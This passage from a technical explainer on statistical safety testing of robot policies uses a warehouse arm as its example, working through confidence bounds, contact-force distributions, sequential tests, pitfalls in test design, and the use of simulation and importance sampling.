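The randomised bound is awkward for a safety claim, though, because two testers with identical results will report different limits if they draw different random numbers. If U is above 0.95 after a test without failures, the bound is zero, which amounts to claiming that the arm never fails. A manufacturer who disliked the first draw could make another without disclosing it. Randomising also gains little in a test as large as the arm's, since an arm with a failure probability of exactly 1% already passes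 4.95% of 299-trial tests, almost the full 5% allowed. Clopper-Pearson seems the better choice for the arm, and the randomised bound suits research on a few dozen trials.

### Bounding the contact forces

Counting failures discards information about how hard the arm hits. A touch of 5 newtons and a blow of 99 newtons both count as successes under the arm's 100-newton limit. The sensors on the dummies record the greatest force in each trial, and the testers can use those measurements too.

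Average force can hide the rare, hard blows that a safety tester is looking for. Suppose arm A presses on the dummy with 30 newtons on every cart, while arm B presses with 20 newtons on 99 carts out of 100 and with 400 newtons on the other one. Arm B has the lower average, 23.8 newtons, but delivers about one 400-newton blow per shift. A test of 50 carts would miss these blows 61% of the time.

Data from GS and colleagues show the same effect. The researchers gave a simulated robot a goal to reach and a safety budget of 100 penalty points per run. Over 10,000 runs it averaged 29 points but went over budget on 2.1% of them. With noise added to its sensing, the average rose only to 40, but the robot went over budget on 15% of runs.

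An average is also hard to bound. If the testers do not know the greatest possible force, no number of trials can set an upper limit on the average, because a blow too rare to appear in the test could raise it by any amount. Even when the range is known, the standard formula, *Hoeffding's inequality*, gives a margin proportional to that range. In the same simulated task, the robot's average reward was 21.7, but after 10,000 runs the formula guaranteed only that the true average was above −278. Newer methods treat each trial as a bet against a supposed average, and *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes them as the state of the art.

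Vincent and colleagues prefer to bound the whole distribution of scores. For the arm, this means the proportion of carts on which the greatest force stays at or below 10 newtons, 20 newtons and every other level. They start from the *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality*. It implies that, with confidence 1 − α, the true proportion is nowhere lower than the observed one by more than

ε = √(ln(1/α) / 2n).

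For 299 trials at 95% confidence, ε is 7.1 percentage points. If 270 of the 299 trials (90.3%) stayed at or below 40 newtons, the testers can claim at least an 83.2% probability of staying at or below that force. If 150 trials (50.2%) stayed at or below 15 newtons, they can claim at least 43.1% for that force. The claims for all force levels hold simultaneously at 95% confidence, without a Bonferroni correction. Vincent and colleagues use an exact version of this margin, which is always narrower, most noticeably in small samples.

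Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) built the inequality into a tool, described in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, that checks mathematical models by running them many times at random. In one example they ran a model 1,000 times. They could give only a lower limit of 11.8 for the average outcome, because the outcome had no known maximum. From the same runs, they placed the *30% quantile*, the value that 30% of outcomes do not exceed, between 10 and 11.

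For rare blows, however, the margin is far too wide. Even if all 299 trials stay below 100 newtons, the inequality gives an upper limit of 7.1% on the share of carts that exceed that force, whereas simply counting failures gives a limit of 1%. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take 14,979 trials, or 52 days of continuous testing.

They can make a stronger claim by using only the largest force in the test. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses the zero-failure formula to calculate how many samples are needed to bound a quantile. Applied to the arm, its rule means that after 299 trials the testers can claim with 95% confidence that at least 99% of carts produce no more force than the largest they recorded. If that was 62 newtons, they can state the 1% limit for 62 newtons instead of 100 without running more trials.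 An arm whose largest force was 97 newtons would pass the same test with a much smaller margin, so the report should include the margin.

Even this claim doesn't cover how hard the blows on the remaining 1% of carts might be. One measure that includes them is the *conditional value-at-risk*, which here is the average force on the worst 1% of carts. The sample-size rule in that work requires 14,979 trials for this measure too. Physically limiting the force of the arm's motors would be a more practical protection.

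### Choosing between two versions

Developers often need to know which of two policies is better before they submit one for testing, and this usually takes more trials than people expect. Abuelsamen calculates that with 20 trials each, two policies whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points are statistically indistinguishable. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a method for stopping a comparison as soon as the evidence is sufficient, and reports one comparison that took about ten times as many trials as researchers normally run.

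Graded scores can reduce the number of trials needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) compares policies by how far they get with a task. Abuelsamen reports that this cut the number of hardware trials by about 45%, and that it took 18 trials to establish one difference that would have taken 80 pass-or-fail trials.

Counting dangerous contacts is seldom a practical way to compare two arms, because such contacts are so rare. The developers would need about 4,700 trials of each arm to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that fails on 1% of carts from one that fails on 0.5%, using an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level. They would learn more quickly by comparing the contact forces, provided they look at the largest forces as well as the average.

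## Running the trials and deciding when to stop

The calculation behind the 299 trials assumes that the testers draw every cart at random, that no trial affects another, that the testers notice every failure, and that they don't change the length of the test because of the results. Breaking one of these assumptions usually makes the arm look safer than it is. Readers can't detect this from the final record, which still shows 299 carts and no failures.

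### Hand-picked starting conditions

A learned policy may do well from one starting condition and badly from another that looks similar to a person. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, tested two policies that fold a T-shirt with two robot arms. They laid the shirt out in five ways and ran each policy five times from each layout. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of trials overall, but both always succeeded from three of the layouts and mostly failed from a fourth. If the researchers had tested one policy mainly on easy layouts and the other mainly on hard ones, they might have concluded that one policy was far better.

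An attendant who chooses the carts in the warehouse will probably skip the awkward ones. Suppose 5% of carts have parcels stacked above the rim, and the arm hits someone in 20% of trials with those carts and in no other trials. Its failure probability is then 1%. If the attendant replaces half of the overfull carts with neater ones, the failure rate in the test falls to 0.5%, and the arm's chance of passing rises from 5% to 22%.

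Comparing the tested carts with the operational profile can expose this. A random draw of 299 carts should include about 15 overfull ones, and fewer than 2% of such draws include seven or fewer. To prevent the problem, a computer should draw the whole list of carts before the first trial. The testers then work through it in order and record every substitution. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend marks on the table or an overlaid camera image to help testers place objects exactly where the plan requires.

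### Drift during the test

The same researchers retested one of the shirt policies after reorganising their laboratory. It had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four of the layouts before the reorganisation, but it failed in all eight trials from those layouts afterwards. If its success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400. Something in the surroundings had probably changed, and the researchers could detect it because they had used the same layouts both times.

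The arm's conditions may change more gradually, as sunlight moves across the bay, the gripper pads wear smooth and the camera mount works loose. Suppose the failure probability rises steadily from zero on the first cart to 2% on the last. The average is 1%, so this arm has about the same 5% chance of passing as one that stays at 1% throughout. But if it passes, its chance of failing on each cart will be 2% by the end of the test and still rising.

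Testers can watch for drift by repeating a reference trial about every 25 carts, with identical parcels and a dummy on a fixed path. These trials do not count towards the 299. If their contact forces gradually rise, something has changed. Testers should also run the counted trials in random order and spread them across the times of day and states of wear in the profile, because a test that uses only new gripper pads does not support any claim about worn ones.

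### Trials that share a setup

Testers often prepare the bay once and then run a batch of carts. Those trials share one camera calibration and one arrangement of dummies, so they may tend to succeed or fail together. The problem is greater if nobody resets the scene between trials. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulation framework from Holiday Robotics, includes seven industrial tasks in which the robot does job after job without a reset. This is closer to real factory work, but one job can affect the next. A parcel that the arm drops while unloading one cart may be in its way when it unloads the next.

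The *within-run correlation*, ρ, measures how alike the outcomes in a run are. It is 0 if two trials from the same run are no more alike than two from different runs, and 1 if all the trials in a run have the same outcome. For n trials in runs of m, the number of independent trials that would carry the same information is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 300 trials in 10 runs of 30 and a correlation of 0.1 within runs, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. The 300 trials therefore provide about as much information as 77 independent trials. If none fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about 3.8%, compared with about 1% if all 300 trials were independent.

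A within-run correlation of 0.1 can easily arise, and it can make a test without failures much more likely. Suppose the testers calibrate the camera before each run, and about one calibration in 11 is poor. After a poor calibration the arm hits a dummy on 11% of carts, and after a good one it never does. Over many runs it fails on 1% of carts, and the within-run correlation is 0.1. If the testers recalibrated for every cart, the arm would have a 5% chance of completing 300 carts without a failure. If they calibrate once for each of 10 runs of 30 carts, the chance is 39%, mainly because all ten calibrations may well be good.

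If no trial fails, testers cannot estimate the correlation within runs from the outcomes, because these are all the same. Contact forces may show it, if they vary more between runs than within them. The most cautious remedy is to count each run as one trial. Ten runs without a failure then support an upper bound of only 26% on the probability of failure, but the bound holds however strongly the trials within a run are correlated. Keeping runs short is less demanding. With a correlation of 0.1, the 1% claim needs about 1,170 trials in runs of 30, about 420 in runs of five, and 299 if the testers set up the bay afresh for every cart.

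### Failures that nobody records

The failure detector can be wrong too. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a trial in which a robot poured ice into a sink, hesitated over the table and then tipped the cup over while putting it down. Three of their team watched, and two scored the trial as a failure and the third as a success. The policy's own signals are no more reliable. Abuelsamen describes a method for turning objects in a robot hand that measures the error when the policy predicts that it has reached the goal and stops, so that prediction affects the trial's result. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of robot learning, *Physical AI*, that a closed gripper does not prove that the robot is holding anything. The detector should therefore measure the harm directly, as the force sensors on the dummies do.

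Suppose the sensors register only 80% of blows above the limit. After 299 trials without a recorded failure, the testers can claim that the rate of *recorded* failures is at most 1%. The true rate could be as high as 1.25%, and they would need 373 trials to support the claim that it is at most 1%.

Testers can measure the sensors' detection rate by striking the dummies with known forces. If the sensors register all of 59 blows, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least 95%. Some blows should be glancing and some should land between sensors, because those are the most likely to go unrecorded. The bounds on the detection rate and the failure rate each have a 5% risk of being wrong, so a claim that relies on both has a risk of up to 10% unless the testers use a higher confidence level for each.

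People still have to judge some cases, such as whether an attendant pressed the emergency stop to prevent a collision. Kress-Gazit and colleagues advise that the person who writes the success criteria should not apply them, because a second person is more likely to notice gaps in the wording. They also don't let the people who demonstrate tasks to the robot score its trials, since those people know how to set up the scene to suit the robot. When comparing policies, they alternate between them without telling the scorer which one is running. For the arm, a scorer can review the video and force record without knowing the version or the trial number. A scorer who knows that this is cart 298 in a test with no failures so far may be reluctant to record one.

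### Restarting the count

Some testers start again from zero after each failure and stop when the arm has completed 299 carts in a row. Any arm that does not fail on every cart will eventually pass this test. An arm with a failure probability of 1% needs about 1,920 carts on average, or 160 hours. An arm with a failure probability of 2% needs about 21,000 on average, which is more than ten weeks of continuous running. In both cases the testers can truthfully report 299 consecutive carts without a failure, so readers need the complete log to find out how many carts came before them.

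Restarting seems more reasonable when the developers repair the policy after each failure, because the repaired policy is a new version and needs its own trials. But if a repair achieves nothing, the testers are still repeating the same test until the arm passes by chance. They can limit the overall risk of this to 5% by allowing 2.5% for the first attempt and halving the allowance with each new attempt. The first three attempts then need 368, 437 and 505 trials without a failure.

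The testers should put these rules in a written plan before the first trial, along with the list of carts, the length of the runs and the scoring instructions. The plan also needs a rule for trials that go wrong for other reasons, such as a dummy losing power, and the safe choice is to count them as failures.

### Getting the same result from two testers

Two testers who follow the same plan may still disagree. An arm that fails once in 1,000 carts passes the 299-trial test 74% of the time, so two testers who each run that test will reach opposite verdicts 38% of the time. With the 773-trial test that allows three failures, they will disagree less than 2% of the time.

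Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, studied whether robot tests give repeatable results. They adapted a positioning test from ISO 9283, a standard for measuring industrial robots' performance, and ran the whole procedure three times each on a robot arm and a humanoid. The arm's average displacement was 0.017 millimetres each time. The humanoid's average changed substantially from one run to the next, which they attribute partly to the robot and partly to the test. They also repeatedly ran a published program that estimates the crash risk of an automated vehicle. Pairs of runs on the same driving system gave clearly different estimates, even though each run continued until its own margin of error was small.

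Weng and colleagues' remedy is an extra step for any test that estimates an average from samples. It builds on earlier methods that divide the range of possible results into cells. In a simplified example, testers who estimate failure rates of 1.1% and 1.3% could both report "between 1% and 1.5%". Wider cells make agreement more likely but the result less precise. Weng and colleagues prove limits on the method's accuracy and on the testing it requires. Testers can sample in different ways if each reaches the specified accuracy, which would help laboratories with different equipment apply one standard. However, two laboratories may agree on a figure that is too low if, for example, both choose tidy carts.

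### Wald's sequential test

A zero-failure test can stop early only if the arm fails a trial, whereas a *sequential test* can stop as soon as there is enough evidence to pass or reject the arm, while controlling both error rates. The statistician Abraham Wald published the classic version in 1945.

For the arm, the testers might compare an acceptable failure probability of 0.1% with an unacceptable one of 1%, and allow a 5% risk of each kind of error. After every trial they calculate how many times more likely the results so far would be at 1% than at 0.1%. This ratio starts at 1. A trial without a failure multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and a failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.001, or 10. The testers reject the arm if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and pass it if the ratio falls to 1/19.

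| Failures so far | Pass after this many clean trials | Reject if the latest failure comes by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | not applicable |
| 1 | 580 | never |
| 2 | 835 | trial 185 |
| 3 | 1,089 | trial 440 |

An arm with no failures passes after 326 trials, 27 more than in the zero-failure test. One failure alone never leads to rejection, because it can raise the ratio to 10 at most. An arm with one failure passes once it has completed 580 clean trials. Two failures within the first 185 trials lead to rejection.

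The additional 27 trials make the test much less likely to reject a good arm. An arm that fails once in 1,000 carts has a 72% chance of passing at trial 326, and the test rejects it only about 2% of the time, compared with 26% for the 299-trial test. A 628-trial test that allows two failures rejects this arm nearly as rarely, but Wald's test takes only about 415 trials on average for the same arm. Wald's test also rejects bad arms quickly, with a 55% chance of rejecting an arm with a 1% failure probability within 185 trials, or about 15 hours. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average at the two chosen failure probabilities.

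Wald's thresholds are approximations, and in this test the risk of passing an arm with a 1% failure probability is about 5.1%. The test also has no fixed length. If an arm's failure probability is about 0.4%, the likelihood ratio may stay between the thresholds for a long time, because the results fit neither of the two failure probabilities being compared well. The testers should set a maximum number of trials beforehand and reject any arm that reaches it without a decision. Rejecting these arms cannot increase the risk of passing an unsafe one.

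### Tests that may stop at any time

Researchers who compare two policies seldom know what success rates to expect, so they cannot choose the two figures needed for Wald's test. Many check the results as they arrive and stop when the difference seems convincing. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* simulated this habit with Barnard's test, a common way to compare two success rates after a fixed number of trials. When the test was repeated as results came in, it identified one of two equally good policies as better more than the permitted 5% of the time.

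The same work introduced STEP, a test that allows such repeated checks. Researchers choose the maximum number of trials, and STEP spreads the permitted risk of error evenly over them. Before the first trial, a computer calculates which scores would let the researchers stop without exceeding the risk allowed up to that point. In a hardware test comparing two training stages of a towel-folding policy, which had success rates of 56% and 92%, STEP reached a verdict after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum chosen, whereas the researchers had run 50. It reached no verdict after 100 trials each of two policies that had succeeded 68% and 76% of the time.

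Another of its comparisons involves rates closer to those that matter for safety. In a simulated block-stacking task, one policy never succeeded and the other succeeded in 3% of trials. STEP needed 225 trials of each to distinguish them with a 1% risk of error, while two earlier sequential methods needed 329 and 417.

N-SCORE, the method in *Beyond Binary Success*, accepts any score between 0 and 1, including partial credit for an unfinished task. Its guarantee is *anytime-valid*, meaning that it holds whenever the researchers decide to stop. The method resembles a gambler betting against the supposition that the new policy is no better than the old one:

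1. The gambler starts with a capital, X, of 1.
2. Before each pair of trials, he chooses a stake, ξ, between 0 and 1, using only the earlier results.
3. Each policy performs one trial, and he multiplies X by 1 + ξ(new score − old score).
4. If X reaches 1/α, he stops and declares the new policy better. For a 5% risk of error, 1/α is 20. Otherwise he runs another pair or gives up without a verdict.

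With a stake of 0.5, X grows by half when only the new policy succeeds (a win) and falls by half when only the old one does (a loss). Eight wins in a row take X past 20. With a stake of 1, five wins are enough, but one loss reduces X to zero permanently. N-SCORE adjusts the stake after each pair, using the pattern of scores so far to make X grow quickly.

To see why early stopping is safe, suppose the new policy is no better than the old one. The average difference between the new and old scores is then zero or negative, so X cannot grow on average, whatever the stake, and its expected value never exceeds 1. If X had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, a gambler who stopped there would have an expected capital of more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. The chance is therefore at most 5%, a result known as *Ville's inequality*. This limit covers every moment at which X might reach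 20, so the researchers can check after each pair without adding to the risk, whereas each extra check in an ordinary test is another chance to make an error.

The method limits the chance of declaring the new policy better when it is not. *Beyond Binary Success* misstates this guarantee in its main theorem as a limit on the chance that the new policy is no better, given that the test has declared it better.

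The researchers tried N-SCORE on existing records of robots performing long household and workshop tasks. In each comparison, one policy was trained on many tasks and then refined on one, and the other was trained on that task alone. The table gives the total number of trials for both policies combined, using the full number when a method reached no verdict.

| Comparisons | Fixed number of trials | STEP, pass or fail | N-SCORE, partial credit |
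|---|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Five hardware tasks | 500 | 376 | 286 |

In simulation, N-SCORE used 70% fewer trials than the fixed number, and most of its advantage over STEP came from giving trials partial credit. With pass-or-fail scores on artificial data, STEP took 95 trials on average and N-SCORE took about 120. On the hardware tasks, an older betting method given the same partial credit needed 260 trials, slightly fewer than N-SCORE.

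### Why these savings do not extend to rare harm

Researchers have mostly used STEP and N-SCORE to compare how well policies perform tasks, but the better performer may be more dangerous. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested three policies that flip a pancake and serve it. One succeeded in 11 of 17 trials and collided with something in two of them. Another succeeded in 4 of 23 trials but never collided with anything. Two collisions are too few to show that the first policy is less safe.

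Researchers could give N-SCORE a safety score instead, such as 1 for a trial without a dangerous contact and 0 for a trial with one. But if such contacts are rare, nearly every pair of trials is a tie, which leaves X unchanged. Even a clear result would show only that one policy is safer than the other, not put an upper bound on how often the safer policy makes dangerous contact. Both methods also assume independent trials under constant conditions, so they do not correct for drift or a shared setup.

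The betting idea does work for a limit on the arm's failure probability. Suppose the testers bet against the hypothesis that this probability is 1% or more. In the boldest bet, a clean cart multiplies X by 1/0.99 and a failure reduces it to zero. X exceeds 20 after 299 clean carts, so the zero-failure test is a bet of this kind. In a more cautious bet, a clean cart multiplies X by 0.999/0.99 and a failure divides it by 10. X then exceeds 20 after 332 clean carts, and the arm can still pass after a failure. This is Wald's test with a pass threshold of 1/20 instead of 1/19, which keeps the risk of passing an unsafe arm at or below 5%. Being able to stop at any time therefore adds 33 trials, which take less than three hours. Unlike the comparisons of task performance, though, the test still takes hundreds of trials.

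### Choosing the best of several policies

Developers often train several policies and submit the one with the best results, which may just be the luckiest. Suppose they have ten policies that all fail on slightly more than 1% of carts. Each has nearly a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A Bonferroni correction lowers the allowed risk of error to 0.5% per policy, which requires 528 trials for each policy, or 5,280 in all.

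Ranking all the policies needs a larger correction, because ten policies form 45 pairs and the researchers could get any of them wrong. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less wasteful correction. It runs N-SCORE on every pair and gives each pair a share of the permitted risk of error. When it settles one comparison, it passes that pair's share to the comparisons still open, which then need less evidence. It also directs new trials to the policies in those open comparisons.

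Badithela and colleagues tried AnyRank on more than 7,000 recorded trials of over 20 policies. For four policies from RoboArena, a benchmark that collects robot trials from many contributors, AnyRank needed about half as many trials as a Bonferroni correction. The saving was smaller in one set of artificial data with five policies, where AnyRank used 1,102 trials instead of 1,170. Researchers can also supply a guess at the ranking, for example from simulation. A bad guess may increase the number of trials needed but not the risk of error. In one hardware comparison, a good guess saved only 9 trials out of 204.

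They also found errors in rankings that did not account for chance. After 1,200 trials, the method behind RoboArena's leaderboard ranked one policy above another. AnyRank, using more data, found with 90% confidence that the second policy was better. The leaderboard method also ordered a set of seven policies differently after 2,450 trials than after 5,106. With the same 5,106 trials, AnyRank identified the two weakest policies and left the other five unranked.

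The arm's developers can use development trials to choose one policy by any method they like, without producing a full ranking, and submit only that policy to the safety test. It needs 299 trials on freshly drawn carts, with no correction for the nine policies they rejected. The trials used to choose it cannot count towards the 299, because good luck in those trials may be the reason they chose it.

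## Using simulation to save physical trials

The arm's 299 physical trials take 25 hours of running time, and someone has to load every cart. A computer can simulate thousands of carts overnight with nobody at risk, and the same formulas give confidence bounds for simulated trials. But those bounds apply only to the simulated arm. The real arm may behave differently, and only physical trials can show how large this *sim-to-real gap* is.

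### Statistical model checking

In *statistical model checking*, a computer draws starting conditions at random, simulates the robot from each one and checks every run against a formal specification. It then uses the results to calculate a bound on the probability of a violation. The method needs only the outcome of each run, so it works for controllers that are too large to verify by proof.

Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied the method to a simulated walking robot. Its controller was a neural network with two layers of 400 units, which the best proof tools of the time could not handle. The specification required the robot to walk past a set distance within five seconds while staying upright, keeping close to a straight line and never tilting or turning by more than 45 degrees. Each run started with the feet at a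 random position and speed. The method tested whether the probability of meeting the specification was above 80%, 88% or 98%. The table shows the verdicts at a permitted error of 1% and the average number of runs each took.

| Distance (model units) | Above 80%? | Above 88%? | Above 98%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | Yes, 13 runs | Yes, 42 runs | No, 74 runs |
| 3.0 | Yes, 160 runs | No, 140 runs | No, 11 runs |

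The robot therefore covers the shorter distance safely in between 88% and 98% of runs, and the longer one in between 80% and 88%. Tests take longest when the true probability is close to the threshold, but even the slowest took only about half a second of computing on average.

These thresholds are loose compared with the arm's. Even the strictest allows a 2% probability of failure, and the robot did not meet it. A "yes" at that 98% threshold would have required at least 228 runs.

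The stopping rule also has a flaw. The program recalculates an ordinary Clopper-Pearson figure after each batch of runs and stops as soon as the figure falls below the permitted error. These repeated checks increase the risk of a wrong verdict, as extending the arm's test after a failure does, although Zarei and colleagues state that the rule keeps the error within the limit. The flaw had no visible effect here, since all 100 repetitions of each test in the table gave the same verdict. But for a robot whose true probability is very close to the threshold, the error rate could be far above 1%. Simulated runs take little effort, so testers can avoid the problem by fixing a large number of runs in advance.

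A specification can also give each run a score for how comfortably the robot met it. Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, use the lowest score so far as a lower limit for future runs. This is the same rule that the arm's testers can apply to the largest contact force. After 5,000 runs, the rule gives 99.3% confidence that at most one run in 1,000 will score below that limit.

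However, the method samples starting conditions uniformly from all possible ones, so this one in 1,000 is a share of possible conditions. The share of carts at a particular site may be very different, so the arm's simulator should draw its carts from the operational profile.

### What a million simulated carts can show

If the simulated arm gets through a million carts without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability is 0.0003%. The bound for the real arm depends on how far the two arms differ. One measure of this is the *total variation distance* between the outcomes of real and simulated trials, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any single event. A dangerous contact is one such event, so

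|p(real) − p(simulated)| ≤ total variation distance.

If the distance is 1%, the bound for the real arm is 1.0003%. Another nine million simulated carts without a failure would reduce it to 1.00003%. After the first few thousand runs, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from this distance, which more simulation cannot reduce.

Testers also cannot easily establish that the distance is as small as 1%. If the simulated arm practically never fails, showing that the real arm's failure probability is at most one percentage point higher means showing that it is at most 1%. That takes 299 physical trials without a failure, which is the test that simulation was supposed to replace.

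Success rates in simulation and on the real robot can differ greatly. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and in 47 of 50 trials of the same task on the real arm. That simulator greatly underestimated the policy's success rate, but one with the wrong friction for cardboard could just as easily overestimate it. Results also differ between simulators. In another of Abuelsamen's examples, a set of two-handed grasps succeeded 54% of the time in one simulator and about half as often in a second, which used a lower friction coefficient.

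### Allowing for the gap

Testers can add an allowance to their bound for the gap between simulation and reality. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) measures this gap with the *one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance*. For each level of the arm's contact force, testers would take the proportion of simulated carts that stay at or below it and subtract the proportion of real carts that do. The distance is the largest of these differences. It counts only differences that make the real arm worse than the simulated one, so a simulator that overstates the danger needs no allowance.

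For a pass-or-fail result, the distance is how much higher the real failure probability is than the simulated one. The bound for the real robot is the usual Clopper-Pearson bound plus the allowance. With an allowance of half a percentage point, 598 simulated carts without a failure support the 1% claim, but no number of simulated carts can support it if the allowance is a full point. The same adjustment works for forces. With an allowance of half a point, testers need a force that at least 99.5% of simulated carts do not exceed to state one that at least 99% of real carts will not exceed.

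Vincent and colleagues checked these bounds on a simulated four-legged robot. They treated one level of randomness in its starting position as the simulator and other levels as reality. Whenever the true difference between the two was within the allowance, the bounds held at least as often as promised. This confirms the mathematics, but the tester must still choose the allowance, which Vincent and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult. They suggest relying on past experience or comparing simulated and real runs.

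Comparing physical and simulated runs would help little for the arm. Even if the forces in 299 physical trials matched the simulated forces perfectly, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz margin would still be 7.1 percentage points, far too large to support the 1% claim.

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measure the error in the model instead. They find a limit on this error that holds with a stated minimum probability, then add uncertainty of that size to the model. If a controller behaves safely in simulation despite the added uncertainty, it should also behave safely on hardware with a calculable probability. They demonstrated the procedure on a four-legged robot and on the Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots that researchers can operate remotely. The procedure needs hardware tests only to measure the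 model's error, so the same measurements can be used for later controllers, provided those controllers move the robot in similar ways.

For the arm, such a limit would have to hold over whole trials. At ten control steps a second, a five-minute trial has 3,000 steps. If the limit held at 99.9% of steps, and the errors at different steps were independent, only 5% of trials would stay within it throughout. If it held on 99% of whole trials, there would be no guarantee for the other 1%, and confirming even the 99% would take 299 physical trials. The arm's policy also acts on camera images, whose errors are harder to express as a limit than errors in position or speed.

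### Pairing real and simulated trials

Simulation can save physical trials when testers want an average, such as how often the arm empties a cart. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* presents a method called SureSim, which runs some conditions both on hardware and in simulation and many more in simulation only. The estimate of the real average is

average simulated score over all conditions + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired conditions.

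The second term corrects the simulator's bias. For example, the simulated arm might empty 92% of 2,000 carts. The testers then run the real arm on 100 of those carts, and it empties 88 of them, compared with 94 in simulation. The correction is −6 percentage points, so the estimate is 86%. The physical trials alone would have given 88%, because those 100 carts were slightly easier than average in simulation.

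Statisticians call this approach *prediction-powered inference*. They have used it to combine a few human classifications of galaxies with many made by a computer. SureSim adds a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials, using a betting method like those used in sequential tests.

The researchers tested SureSim on a robot arm picking up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They built a computer model of each object from a single photograph. They ran two policies. One had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose policy that they had refined on seven objects and tested from a harder and an easier set of starting positions. Each estimate used 60 paired objects, and all scores gave partial credit.

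| Policy | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of the difference | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, harder positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, easier positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

Pairing helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores. The difference varied about half as much as the real scores for the tomato policy. It varied twice as much for π0 in the easier positions, because the simulator could not predict the few real failures.

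Adding simulated trials narrows the interval only up to a point. For π0 in the harder positions, the interval stopped narrowing after about 500 additional simulated objects, because the remaining uncertainty came from the correction, which was estimated from 60 pairs. The researchers improved the agreement within pairs by using the same random seed for both runs and by averaging 20 simulated runs from slightly different starting positions.

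The correction formula assumes that the paired and additional conditions come from the same distribution, but the additional objects in these experiments came from a public library. In the harder positions, π0 averaged 0.82 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.77 on the library objects. The correction cannot remove that difference, because it compares real and simulated scores only on the paired objects. The arm's testers can avoid this mismatch by drawing all carts from the same operational profile and choosing at random which ones to run on hardware.

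Safety tests resemble the last row of the table, since a robot that is nearly ready for use seldom fails. When failures are rare in both settings, this kind of pairing reduces the variance only if more than half of the simulated failures occur on carts where the real arm also fails. Few simulators are likely to predict individual collisions that well. Pairing saves no physical trials in a zero-failure test, because even if the real and simulated arms both get through the same 299 carts without a failure, the real arm could still fail on 1% of carts that the simulated arm handles safely.

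### Learned world models

Building a physics simulator takes a lot of work. For the arm, someone would have to model the parcels, set the friction and match the lighting in the bay. Testers can instead use a *world model*, a neural network trained on video that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after each action. The policy chooses an action based on the predicted image, the world model predicts the next image, and this repeats until the trial ends. Testers can set up a new scene from a photograph or written description.

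*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* cites a 2025 report on a world model by the robot company 1X as evidence that simulated rankings of policies agree well with real ones. But it warns that world models hallucinate and still have trouble reproducing real motion accurately. A correct ranking also does not imply correct success rates, since a simulator that halved every policy's rate would still rank the policies correctly. For a safety test, a world model would also have to predict contact forces, which do not appear in an image.

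The bounds of Vincent and colleagues also apply to world models, but unless they allow for the gap between prediction and reality, they cover only failures in the predicted video. Paired trials would show how well a world model predicts the outcome on a particular cart. In 2025, the SureSim researchers left that comparison for future work. Testers who want to use a world model for the arm could make the comparison with about 100 development trials, and check whether the difference between predicted and real scores varies less than the real scores do.

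### Importance sampling

If failures are very rare, even simulation becomes slow. With *importance sampling*, the computer deliberately simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use, and then gives each failure less weight to compensate. If f(x) is the probability density of condition x in the operational profile and g(x) is its density in the test, the weight is

w(x) = f(x) / g(x),

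and the estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failed runs divided by the total number of runs. A condition that the test includes 1,000 times too often counts for one-thousandth of a failure each time it causes one.

To see how much this can save, suppose the simulated arm's error in judging a parcel's sideways position is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The arm hits someone if the error to the right exceeds 4.26 centimetres, which happens once in 100,000 carts. With plain sampling, estimating this probability with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and therefore about 10 million runs. At one second per run, they would take 116 days.

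The computer could instead draw the errors from a normal distribution centred on 4.26 centimetres. Half of the runs then fail. A failure at the threshold has a weight of about 0.00011, and larger errors weigh less because they are rarer in use. The estimate reaches the same 10% relative error after about 480 runs, or eight minutes.

This works because the computer samples the region where the failures are. But suppose the arm also has an unknown fault that makes it hit someone whenever the error to the *left* exceeds 4 centimetres. The true failure probability is then about four in 100,000. The shifted sampler will practically never draw such an error, so the estimate will still be about one in 100,000, with a calculated uncertainty of about 10%. In theory the estimate is correct on average, but only because a failure on the left would have a weight of over 200 billion if drawn. Plain sampling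 with 10 million runs would find about 300 of these failures.

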